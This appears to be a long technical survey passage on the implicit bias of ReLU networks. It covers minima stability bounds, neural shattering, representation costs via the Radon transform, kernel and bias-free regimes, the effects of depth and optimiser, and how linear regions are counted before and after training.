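Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, extend the theorem to functions of several inputs. Write the network as f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ(vᵢ · x − bᵢ)₊, where every vᵢ has length 1. If f is a stable exact fit and none of its creases passes through a training point, then

Σᵢ |aᵢ| g(vᵢ, bᵢ) ≤ 1/η − 1/2

The weight g(v, b) is the smaller of two numbers, one for each side of the crease. For the side where v · x > b, the number is

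P(X · v > b)² E[X · v − b | X · v > b] √(1 + ‖E[X | X · v > b]‖²)

A crease again gets little weight if it separates only a few training points from the rest. For normally distributed inputs, the weight falls with the crease's distance from the centre, so large step sizes should push creases outwards. In a test with 100 random points in 20 dimensions, the biases did grow with the step size. On 512 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, larger steps gave smoother functions and better accuracy on new images.

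*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) proves a related bound that also covers deeper networks. But the bound depends on the size of the first layer's weights, and Nacson and colleagues point out that these weights can be large.

### How a stable fit can memorise noise

In high dimensions, creases that cut off few points seriously weaken the limit that large step sizes place on the learned function. If all N inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, a plane can separate any one of them from the others, so a separate neuron can fit each label. Suppose every neuron has an output weight of 1 or −1 and input weights scaled so that it outputs the label yⱼ at its own point. The gradient of that output with respect to the neuron's parameters then has squared length yⱼ² + 2. Each neuron responds to only one of the N points, so it adds a curvature of only (yⱼ² + 2)/N.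 Different neurons have different parameters, so these curvatures lie in perpendicular directions and do not add up.

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) use such a network in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* to prove that any labels between −D and D can be fit exactly with sharpness at most 1 + (D² + 2)/N. The 1 comes from the output constant. With N = 1,000 points and labels between −1 and 1, the sharpness is at most 1.003, so the stability condition permits this fit for step sizes up to 1.99, even though the network has learned nothing about the labels of points outside its small caps.

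Inputs spread evenly through a ball cause a milder version of the problem. Liang, Qiao and colleagues show that the weight of a crease at distance t from the centre is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2) near the surface, where d is the number of inputs. The number of separate caps near the surface also grows exponentially with d. For stable networks trained on N examples, the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)) in the worst case. At this rate, halving the gap for d = 50 takes about 47 million times as much data. For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks at about N^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

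This failure, called neural shattering, also occurred in an experiment that trained 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy samples of a linear function with ten inputs. With step size η = 0.9 and no weight decay, each neuron was active on at most about 10 percent of the data but kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, because the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and η = 0.01, the error was 0.055. The runs also differ in step size, but the smaller step size alone would have loosened the stability bound.

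The outcome depends heavily on the shape of the data. If the inputs fill a few m-dimensional balls inside a much larger space, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least roughly as fast as N^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the dimension of the larger space. In an experiment with 50 inputs and noise of variance 1, the error was 1.02 for data on a sphere and 0.07 for data on 20 lines. Another experiment used the same true function to label images of handwritten digits and Gaussian inputs. The network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on the images it did not fit the noise for tens of thousands of steps.

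Two papers also find that how much flatness helps generalisation depends on the task. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that, for targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, a class of exact fits that generalise badly is much sharper than the flattest fits. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds that, when the target is the product of two inputs that are each 1 or −1, fits that memorise and fits that generalise can have the same sum of Hessian eigenvalues, a measure of sharpness, although the generalising ones have smaller weights.

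### Where training can stop and where it does stop

The stability theorems rule out some functions as end points of training, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches any of the remaining ones, or determine which one. For example, take the model f = uv with the label 1 and the loss ½(uv − 1)². The sharpness of an exact fit is u² + v², which can be any number from 2 upwards. From u = 3 and v = 0, gradient flow ends at a sharpness of 9.2. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends at 9.1, although the stability limit is 20. With η = 0.25 the limit is 8, so gradient descent cannot settle near 9.2, and it ends at about 5.7. The limit explains why gradient descent leaves the path of gradient flow but not why it stops at 5.7. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) analyses a similar two-parameter model and finds a threshold step size below which gradient descent stays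 close to gradient flow.

Gradient descent may also never converge. *Rod Flow* (2026) considers the loss (S/2)w² − (Q/4)w⁴, whose curvature is S at the minimum and decreases away from it. If S is slightly above 2/η, gradient descent stays bounded and can jump back and forth between two points, each √((S − 2/η)/Q) from the minimum. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) finds that with more parameters, the cycles can be long and the motion can become chaotic.

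Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the training error will be low enough for their rate to hold, though it was in their simulations. Lowering the step size η near the end of training raises the limit on sharpness, but Nacson and colleagues cite experiments in which the final sharpness often still reflected the larger initial step size.

With small steps, the bound hardly restricts the function. At η = 0.001 its right-hand side is 999.5, while the five fits in the table have weighted slope changes of at most 0.56. Stability therefore does not distinguish between these fits, and the initial weights determine which one the network learns.

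## Several inputs, several layers and the limits of a general rule

The kink counts for one input rely on training points having an order on a line and on every piecewise-linear function with finitely many kinks being a two-layer ReLU network. Neither fact holds with two or more inputs. Each neuron's crease runs along an entire line or hyperplane, so no two-layer network of finite width can compute a function that is flat except for a single pyramid, because the pyramid's creases all stop at its base.

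### The Radon transform and the cost of a function

A CT scanner uses X-rays to measure the total density of a body along many lines. Similarly, the Radon transform of a function of two inputs gives the function's integral along every line in the plane. With d inputs, hyperplanes replace the lines. A hyperplane is the set of points x with w · x = b. The unit vector w gives its orientation, and the number b gives its position. The neuron a(w · x − b)₊ has its crease along this hyperplane, and its slope changes by a across the crease.

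Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, use this connection to extend the representation cost of Savarese and colleagues to several inputs. They start from the Laplacian of f, the sum of its second derivatives in all coordinate directions. A neuron has no curvature away from its crease, so the Laplacian at a point x adds up the weights of all the creases that pass through x. Applying the Radon transform after some further differentiation recovers the weight of each crease. If biases and a linear term are free, d is odd, and f is smooth and integrable, the cost is

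R(f) = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) ∫∫ |∂^(d+1)F(w, b)/∂b^(d+1)| db dw

where F(w, b) is the integral of f over the hyperplane. For d = 1 a hyperplane is a single point and w can only be 1 or −1, so the formula reduces to ∫ |f″(x)| dx. For a finite network whose creases are all different, the cost is the sum of the |aᵢ|, again a total change of slope.

The number of derivatives in the formula for the weight penalty grows with the number of inputs, so the same shape can have a larger or even infinite penalty. With three inputs, the penalty is about 46 for the bump (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the origin and the function is zero for r above 1. With five inputs it is infinite, so two-layer networks need ever larger weights to approximate the bump more closely. Shrinking a bump to a tenth of its radius at the same height multiplies its penalty by ten. Ongie and colleagues point out that with fewer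 derivatives in the formula, the fit with the smallest penalty would consist of spikes at the training points.

The pyramid (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊ also has infinite cost, although a network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly, using four neurons for the absolute values and one for the outer ReLU. More generally, a piecewise-linear function has infinite cost if it is zero outside a bounded region and at least one of its creases is not parallel to any other. Ongie and colleagues conjecture that a piecewise-linear function has finite cost only if a finite network with one hidden layer can represent it. Among piecewise-linear functions, small weights therefore favour those built from creases that extend across the whole input space.

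They also show that no kernel has this cost as its norm. Two neurons with different creases and a = 1 cost 1 each, and their sum and difference cost 2 each. In a kernel's function space, the squared norms of the sum and difference of two functions must add up to twice the sum of the two functions' squared norms. That would be 4 here, but the squared costs of the sum and difference add up to 8.

### A finite network among the minimisers

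Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove that a finite network is enough to minimise the error on N training points plus this penalty. Among all functions for which the penalty is defined, some minimiser is a linear term plus a two-layer network with at most N − d − 1 neurons. The result requires the data to determine a linear function uniquely, so the training inputs cannot all lie on one hyperplane. With one input variable (d = 1), the bound is N − 2, the number of interior points at which a linear spline can bend.

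The theorem also applies to ordinary training with weight decay on the neurons' weights. If a network has at least N − d − 1 neurons, the global minimisers of its penalised loss also solve the problem over functions, so making the network wider doesn't lower the minimum.

This is weaker than the results for one input. Parhi and Nowak note that other minimisers can exist and need not be sparse. With several inputs, limiting the number of neurons also restricts the number of regions much less, because creases can cross. For 100 training points on a line, 98 neurons make at most 99 pieces, while for 100 points in the plane, 97 neurons can make 4,754 regions.

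There is also no single linear spline to start from. Take the corners of a square, with label 1 at (1, 1) and label 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Splitting the square into two triangles along one diagonal gives the fit (x₁ + x₂ − 1)₊, and splitting it along the other gives min(x₁, x₂). Each fit has one crease and a penalty of √2. No exact fit has a smaller penalty, because a neuron with a = 1 contributes at most 1/√2 to the difference f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1), which must equal 1 to match the labels. The two fits predict 0 and 0.5 at the centre of the square. Their average predicts 0.25 there and has the same penalty, but it has two creases. Choosing the fit with the fewest creases would therefore rule out the average but not decide between the original two.

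Penalising the biases would select min(x₁, x₂), whose crease passes through the origin. As with one input, that choice depends on where the data lie.

### When kernel fits predict like linear functions

In the kernel regime, predictions can be simpler than piecewise linear when the input has many dimensions. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, consider inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of samples is well below d², no method with a rotation-invariant kernel can predict better than the best linear function. With between d and d² samples, kernel regression with a suitable small penalty matches the best linear function. With between d² and d³ samples, it matches the best quadratic function, and so on. For d = 100, a kernel method therefore needs on the order of 10,000 samples before it can learn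 any curvature.

The result applies to infinitely wide networks of any depth in the kernel regime, because their kernels are rotation-invariant when the initial weights are independent and normally distributed.

Random inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine u between two of them is of order 1/√d, so the quadratic part of the kernel varies by only about 1/d from one pair to the next. Over n samples, the combined effect of these variations on the kernel matrix is of order √n/d, which is negligible when n is far below d². This leaves a linear kernel, a constant and an extra term that appears only when a point is paired with itself. This term can let the kernel fit every label exactly while hardly affecting predictions at new inputs. So "linear" here describes prediction error, and the fitted function can still bend near every training point.

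Limited width has a similar effect even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that with between d and d² neurons, training only the output weights of the linearised network works as well as fitting a linear function, and training only the hidden weights works as well as fitting a quadratic one. In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, the linearised network with trained hidden weights predicted a cubic target no better than a constant. A network with hidden weights chosen to suit that target had a much smaller error, so the failure comes from linearisation rather than from what two-layer networks can express.

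### Networks without biases

Many theoretical papers drop the biases to simplify the mathematics. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, show how much this can restrict what a network represents. Since (z)₊ = z/2 + |z|/2, a two-layer network without biases is always a linear function plus an even function, which takes the same value at x and −x. The network can therefore represent an odd target, whose value at −x is minus its value at x, only if the target is linear.

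The same limit applies during training. Suppose the inputs are symmetric, so that −x is in the data whenever x is, and the labels are odd. Suppose also that the initial input weights all lie along one line and match the output weights in size, and that the positive and negative output weights have equal sums of squares. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ReLU network then computes a linear function throughout training. It follows the same path as a network with no activation function, but at half the speed and with weights √2 times as large. It ends at the least-squares solution with the squared loss, and at the largest-margin linear classifier with the logistic loss on linearly separable data.

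Lyu and colleagues had already proved that Leaky ReLU networks reach this classifier on symmetric separable data. The newer result describes the whole training path and does not require the data to be separable. Its condition on the initial weights holds only approximately for small random weights in a wide network, but in simulations the weights stayed within 0.3 percent of the prediction.

Exact symmetry is rare in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also moved one of six data points slightly away from its symmetric position. The network first learned a nearly linear function and kept it for a time roughly inversely proportional to the displacement. It then learned a nonlinear function whose class boundaries ran close to the data points. Stopping training early on nearly symmetric data could therefore make a network look more biased towards linear functions than it is.

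Biases remove the equivalence because a network with biases acts on the extended inputs (x, 1), and the data never contain their mirror images (−x, −1). A second hidden layer also removes it, because deeper networks can compute nonlinear odd functions without biases. However, when Zhang and colleagues trained deeper networks from small weights on a linear target, the networks still formed weight matrices of rank one or two and computed a nearly linear function.

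### What depth changes

In the kernel regime, depth changes little. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, prove that the kernels of deep fully connected ReLU networks have eigenvalues that decay at the same rate as those of two-layer networks. The norm of a rapid oscillation therefore grows with frequency at the same rate for both, and the kernels have essentially the same power to approximate functions. Constants can differ, so networks of different depths may make different predictions. But a second hidden layer makes the weight norm needed to represent the pyramid finite instead of infinite, and that advantage does not carry over to kernels.

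For networks with small weights, great depth leads to a different notion of simplicity, which is easiest to see in networks without activation functions. If the product of L layers is a matrix with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, the smallest possible sum of squared weights per layer is Σ sᵢ^(2/L). For singular values of 4 and 0.25, this is 4.25 with two layers and 2.02 with twenty. As L grows, it approaches 2, the rank of the matrix, and the sizes of the nonzero singular values stop mattering.

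Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, proves that the representation cost of fully connected nonlinear networks with homogeneous activations, such as ReLU, also converges to a kind of rank as depth grows. Roughly, a function has low rank if it can compress its input to a few numbers and compute the output from those. If the network is too deep, the global minimum of the loss has a rank of about 1, even if the data require a higher rank. Jacot argues that an intermediate range of depths recovers the true rank, and that this range grows with the number of data points.

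Low rank does not imply few kinks. Every function computed by a network with one output has rank at most 1 in this sense, because the output is a single number. A sawtooth with a thousand teeth therefore counts as no more complicated than the one-kink fit to the four points of the running example. The rank limit is informative for networks with many outputs, such as autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their inputs, but it does not distinguish between fits to a curve. It also describes minimisers of the loss rather than the path of training.

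### One neuron without a penalty function

Of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly, unpenalised linear regression started from zero finds the shortest. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) proves that no single function of the weights can play the role of length for a ReLU neuron across all datasets. Suppose R(w) is a function of the weights such that whenever gradient flow reaches an exact fit, no other exact fit has a smaller R. Then R must have the same value at every w except possibly zero, so it can't predict which nonzero exact fit training will reach.

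Their main example has three training points with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ is a positive number. The neuron has no bias and starts at w = 0. To fit the first two labels, w must equal (5, −1, s) for some number s. The neuron fits the last label if it is inactive at that point, which is true for every s up to 1. The set of exact fits is therefore the same for every γ, and the shortest has s = 0.

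Gradient flow nevertheless ends at s ≈ −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5. Early in training the second weight is positive, so the neuron is active at the last point and its output there is too large. Correcting this error pushes s below zero. Later the second weight turns negative, the neuron becomes inactive at that point, and s stops changing. All three end points belong to the same set of fits, so a penalty R would have to take the same minimum value at each of them.

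Vardi and Shamir extend the argument to a hidden neuron with a trainable output weight a. Gradient flow preserves a² minus the squared length of w, and this balance is the only bias that a function of the parameters can capture. A general penalty for two-layer networks therefore cannot capture a bias toward small weights or few neurons, because it would have to capture the same bias in a network with only one neuron.

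The theorem excludes exact rules that depend only on the weights and hold for all data. It allows approximate rules, and Vardi and Shamir prove one. If gradient flow started from zero fits the data exactly, the weight vector it reaches is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits exactly. The theorem also allows rules that depend on the data, such as those in the early-alignment results.

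### Data on which the smallest weights nearly win

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, find a more regular outcome for random data in very high dimensions. They train either one neuron with its output weight fixed at 1, or two neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and −1. The labels can be arbitrary as long as none is too close to zero or too large. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, the dimension d must exceed a large constant times n², where n is the number of training points.

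The inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so correcting the error at one point barely changes the output at the others. Training starts with every neuron weakly active at every point. After one gradient step of suitable size, the positive neuron is active only at points with positive labels. This pattern never changes again, so the rest of training is linear regression on those points. It ends at the weights that fit them exactly and are closest to the weights after the first step. The negative neuron does the same for the points with negative labels.

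With high probability, the distance between the trained positive neuron and its counterpart in the smallest-weight solution is of order √(n₋/d), where n₋ is the number of negative labels and d is the number of dimensions. With 50 negative labels and a million dimensions, the distance is about 0.007 times the typical size of a label, up to a constant factor. Lai, Wang and colleagues describe the two solutions as remarkably close.

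However, the smallest-weight solution also gets shorter as d grows. With n₊ positive labels of similar size, its positive neuron has a length of order √(n₊/d). If the labels are balanced, the gap is therefore a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length, however large d is. The gap arises because a finite step can overshoot zero. For example, with two perpendicular inputs of length 1, labels 1 and −1, tiny positive starting weights and a step size of 0.5, one step takes the second component of the neuron's input weight vector to about −0.5. It stays there because the neuron is now inactive at the second input. The neuron ends at (1, −0.5), while the smallest-weight solution is (1, 0). With infinitely small steps, the second component would have stopped at zero.

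This result doesn't contradict Vardi and Shamir, whose theorem concerns a rule that covers every data set and whose example depends on inputs that interact strongly. Lai, Wang and colleagues assume nearly perpendicular inputs and a special initialization. They prove that even then, the outcome differs from the smallest-weight solution whenever there are negative labels. Their exact description of the outcome depends on the labels, the initialization and the step size, so it isn't a function of the weights alone.

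The positive start also matters, because in their simulations a point with a positive label that began inactive stayed inactive, and training ended at a local minimum. For more than two neurons they have only partial results, which require different neurons to start active on separate sets of points.

### Adam and smooth activations

These arguments depend on the optimiser. For a linear model, gradient descent finds the solution nearest its starting point because it moves only in directions that combine the training inputs. Adam can move in other directions because it divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's typical gradient size. For the equation 2u + v = 4, gradient flow from zero ends at (1.6, 0.8), the shortest solution. Adam takes equal steps in both coordinates, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant, so if it converges it ends at about (1.33,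 1.33). This rescaling also breaks the conservation of aᵢ² − wᵢ² − bᵢ², which much of the theory of small initial weights relies on.

An explicit penalty makes the result depend less on the optimiser, because the minimiser of a penalised loss is the same whichever method finds it. The experiments of Drabik and colleagues with Adam and a free linear term support using the minimum-norm theorems when there is a penalty, but they do not show that Adam tends to find functions with few kinks when there is none.

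The activation matters for similar reasons. For strictly increasing activations such as Leaky ReLU, Vardi and Shamir prove that when gradient flow on one neuron reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights. Because the activation is strictly increasing, each label determines the exact value of w · x, so the exact fits form a flat set, as in linear regression. The result does not cover GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, because GELU falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 before rising.

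GELU is smooth enough for the kernel theorem of Lee and colleagues, which excludes ReLU. But rescaling a GELU neuron's weights changes its function, so a penalty on squared weights no longer translates into a penalty on total change of slope. Parhi and Nowak show that the matching penalty depends on the activation, and for squared ReLU it uses the fourth power of the input weights' length instead of the square. A GELU network also has bends instead of exact kinks, and the width of each bend is of order one over the length of the neuron's input weights. With large input weights these bends can look like kinks, but applying the ReLU results to a GELU network trained with Adam assumes that both the activation and the optimiser make little difference.

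## Counting linear regions before and after training

The theorems so far describe the function that training approaches under idealised conditions. Researchers can also count the linear regions of an actual network, of any depth and trained with any optimiser. They find far fewer regions than the architecture allows. But ordinary training hardly lowers the count, and a network with thousands of regions can still compute an almost linear function.

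### How depth can multiply regions

With one input, a single hidden layer of n neurons makes at most n + 1 straight pieces. Further layers can make many more, which Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain as folding. A layer can map several parts of its input range to the same output, and whatever the later layers compute from that output then appears in each of those parts. For example, the function

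T(x) = 2(x)₊ − 4(x − 0.5)₊

rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying T twice gives two such tents with four pieces, and k hidden layers of two neurons each give 2ᵏ pieces on [0, 1]. Ten layers therefore produce 1,024 pieces from 20 neurons, while 20 neurons in a single layer produce at most 21.

Montúfar and colleagues also give an upper limit of 2ᴺ regions for N hidden neurons, because each region corresponds to a different set of active neurons. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a much lower limit along a line through the input space, where hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L make at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)···(n_L + 1) linear pieces. On each piece made by the earlier layers, the weighted sum entering a neuron is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. A layer of n neurons can therefore cut each existing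 piece into at most n + 1. For three layers of 64 neurons, the limit is 65³ = 274,625 pieces.

Small enough changes to the weights never destroy a region, so random weights have a positive probability of producing any attainable number of regions. Montúfar and colleagues add that this probability can be very small. Hanin and Rolnick took a network that computes a sawtooth with exponentially many teeth and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 to its weights and biases. The resulting function had far fewer pieces.

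### The average count at initialisation

Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for random weights and biases, the average number of regions in an interval is at most proportional to the number of neurons times the interval's length. The same holds along a line through an input space with many dimensions. Extra layers therefore add to the average number of regions rather than multiplying it.

The proof counts the kinks of each neuron separately. Write a neuron's output as (z(x) − b)₊, where z(x) is the weighted sum from the previous layer and b is a random threshold, the bias with its sign reversed. The neuron has a kink wherever z(x) = b. Suppose that the weights are already fixed and b is drawn last. As x moves a short distance dx, z moves a distance |z′(x)| dx, and b lies in this range with probability |z′(x)| ρ(z(x)) dx, where ρ is the probability density of b. Adding up over the interval and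 over all neurons gives

average number of kinks = Σ ∫ E[ |z′(x)| ρ(z(x)) ] dx

where a neuron counts at x only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output.

Depth can therefore multiply the count only if the slopes |z′(x)| grow from layer to layer. In the tent network the slope doubles with every layer, so after ten layers the signal crosses its whole range 1,024 times. A common initialisation instead gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. The average slope then stays bounded at any depth, provided the layers are wide enough to keep the sum of 1/width over all layers bounded.

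The formula assumes that the weights have a joint probability density and that the biases have a conditional density given all the weights. The proportional bound also assumes that weights and biases are independent, and that the average slopes and the bias densities are bounded. Biases that all start at exactly zero, as in the networks of Holzmüller and Steinwart, violate these assumptions. Very small biases make the bound loose, because its constant is proportional to the peak of the bias density. With a standard deviation of 0.001, which Hanin and Rolnick used in their experiments, this constant is a thousand times as large as with a standard deviation of 1.

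For networks with several inputs, they prove that the total area of the boundaries between regions is on average at most proportional to the number of neurons. The average distance from a random input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons.

### Measurements during training

The formula for the average count applies to any random network that meets its assumptions, trained or not. But turning it into a bound requires knowing how steeply each neuron's input changes with the network's input and how closely the biases depend on the weights, and theorists know this only at initialisation. Training could tie a bias so tightly to the weights that its density given the weights has a very high peak. Hanin and Rolnick therefore write that their theory suggests, but does not prove, that trained networks have few regions, and the evidence for trained networks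 is experimental.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of several shapes with Adam on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. All the networks reached a test accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. In each of six runs, they counted the regions along 100 lines, each through the origin and a random training image. At initialisation, the number of regions was very close to the number of neurons for every architecture. It fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value over 20 passes through the data. A network with three layers of 64 neurons has a few hundred regions along a line, compared with a theoretical maximum of 274,625.

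By other measures too, the networks were about as complex after training as before. Throughout training, the average distance from a point to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. In a plane through three images of different digits, a network with three layers of 64 neurons had around 40,000 regions, roughly the square of its total number of neurons (192).

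It is also hard to train a network to fit a function with many pieces, even when the network could represent it. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three equally wide hidden layers to reproduce piecewise-linear functions on [0, 1] with an error of at most 0.02 everywhere. Their upper limit on the number of pieces does not rule out fitting a four-piece function with one neuron per layer, but training succeeded reliably only with 36 neurons per layer. Eight pieces required 50 neurons per layer. For 24 and 32 pieces, training failed at every width they tried, up to 64 neurons per layer.

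### How researchers count

It is simple to count linear regions exactly along a line segment. A program starts with the whole segment and goes through the network layer by layer, splitting the segment wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. In a bounded part of a plane, the program can instead move from region to region. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*. Their method computes which neurons form the edges of the current region, then switches these neurons on or off one at a time to enter the neighbouring regions, until it has covered the whole domain.

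For large networks, some researchers count regions by comparing the sets of active neurons at evenly spaced points, but this misses any region that fits between two points. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this error by calculating the distance to the next boundary and stepping just across it. The method works on image classifiers such as ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network.

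The count also depends on how a region is defined. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, find six different definitions in the literature. One of their examples is a network with six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven possible sets of active neurons, but only five of them occur on an area rather than a line or a point. The function has three connected regions on which it is affine, and dividing the plane into convex pieces on which it is affine takes at least four. Counting sets of active neurons can therefore give more regions than the function has.

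Stargalla and colleagues also prove that counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. One can easily decide whether such a network has more than one region by grouping the neurons that share a crease and checking whether their changes of slope cancel.

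Even deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one region is NP-complete under the definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. The network's output is zero except near the points that represent the formula's solutions, so the network has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution. A version with three hidden layers has 1 + k·2ⁿ connected regions if the formula has k solutions. An efficient method that could only tell one region from 2ⁿ + 1 would therefore be enough to solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

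These are worst-case results, and the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. Most studies therefore count regions along lines or in planes, which are tiny samples of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Fewer regions near the data

Counts along whole lines can miss changes close to the training points. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) counted regions near the data in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* and found that the number drops late in training. At about the same time, the networks become more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a wrong answer. The trained functions were flat around the data points, and most of the region boundaries were near the borders between classes. They connect the drop with grokking, a sudden improvement on new or altered inputs long after the training error has become small.

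In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) saw a similar drop in a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer. They trained it on only 1,000 MNIST images, starting with weights twice the usual size. Hanin and Rolnick's 20 passes through MNIST may have been too few to show such a late change, and their lines also run far from the data.

To explain the drop, Patel and Montúfar define a network's local complexity as the expected density of region boundaries at each input, averaged over the data, after adding independent normal noise to every bias. The noise gives the biases the probability density that Hanin and Rolnick's formula needs, so a version of the formula also applies to a trained network with fixed weights. Each neuron contributes in proportion to the length of the gradient of its input z and to the probability density of its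 noisy threshold at z.

Patel and Montúfar use this to relate local complexity to the features that a network learns. The local rank of a layer is the number of independent directions in which its neurons' inputs can change when the network's input changes slightly. If the neurons' gradients stay below a fixed size, local complexity is at most proportional to the sum over layers of the square root of the local rank. A layer whose local rank falls from 100 to 4 contributes a fifth as much to this bound as it did before. In a test on normally distributed data, local complexity and local rank both dropped suddenly late in training, but the relationship was less regular on other data sets.

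They also prove that local complexity is at least a multiple of the average gradient of the output, apart from correction terms that are usually small. So if there are few boundaries near the data, the function is flat there, which makes adversarial examples harder to find by following the gradient. But the multiple shrinks as the later layers get steeper, so the boundaries can become sparser without the function becoming flatter.

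Another upper bound on local complexity depends on the size of the weights, and in experiments stronger weight decay usually lowered local complexity. How local complexity changes during training remains an open problem. In shallow networks it barely changes in the kernel regime, where the kinks stay almost fixed.

### Harder tasks and collapsed networks

Qi and colleagues tested whether harder tasks lead to more regions. They assigned random labels to random points in a square and trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to classify them. Before training, the square contained about 1,150 regions. The table shows the average number of regions over five runs after 50,000 passes through the data.

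| Randomly labelled points | Regions in the square |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

The number of regions first rises with the number of points, as expected if the network needs more pieces to separate them. It then falls steeply, which Qi and colleagues call expressivity saturation. With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes. With a little over 2,200 parameters, it had no realistic chance of memorising that many random labels. The 41 regions therefore result from a failed fit and do not show a preference for simple solutions. The optimiser also affects the count. With 5,000 points, plain SGD left 962 regions after 10,000 passes, compared with 452 for Adam.

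*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares networks trained with labels to self-supervised networks, which are trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. After 100 passes through MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions in a plane through three images and 88 percent accuracy. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had 4,297 regions and 84 percent accuracy. But the number of regions doesn't predict accuracy well, since two other self-supervised methods, SimSiam and BYOL, both had about 3,700 regions but accuracies of 79 and 68 percent.

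Muthivhi and van Zyl also caused representation collapse, in which a network gives nearly the same output for every image, by removing a component of SimSiam that normally prevents it. After about 150 training steps, only about 5 percent of the initial regions remained. The usual warning sign, a shrinking spread of the outputs, became steady only after about 400 steps. A sharp fall in the number of regions can therefore mean that the network is losing the information it needs.

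### Many regions, almost one kink

A region count weights every boundary equally, however little the slope changes there. Suppose 100 neurons fit the four points of the running example, with kinks spread evenly between 1.49 and 1.51 and a slope change of 0.02 each. The network has 101 regions, but its output differs from the one-kink function 2(x − 1.5)₊ by at most about 0.005. Another 100 neurons, with kinks spread between 0 and 3, can approximate the natural cubic spline, also with 101 regions. A count close to the number of neurons can therefore come from a network that approximates a smooth curve or from one that approximates a function with a single kink.

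Local complexity does not remove this ambiguity. If all 100 neurons have their kinks at exactly 1.5, the function has two regions, but independent noise in the biases separates the kinks, which raises the expected number of boundaries to 100. In a network with one hidden layer, the formula does not include the output weights, so a neuron with almost no effect on the output counts as much as any other.

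Gamba and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained image classifiers. They followed closed paths through slightly shifted copies of training images and counted the regions along them. They also calculated what they call the absolute deviation, the area between the network's output and the straight line joining its values at the ends of each path segment. If neighbouring regions have almost the same slope, the boundary between them hardly affects this area.

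The number of regions and the deviation were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across networks and training settings. Replacing some of the training labels with random ones increased the deviation on at least 99 percent of the paths for both ResNet18 and VGG8, an eight-layer convolutional network. But it increased the number of regions on most paths for ResNet18 and reduced it on nearly all paths for VGG8.

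In another experiment, Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 at increasing widths on images of which 20 percent had wrong labels. The number of regions kept rising with width, but the function's deviation from linearity along the paths peaked at about the width where the network could first fit all the labels, then fell together with the error on new images.

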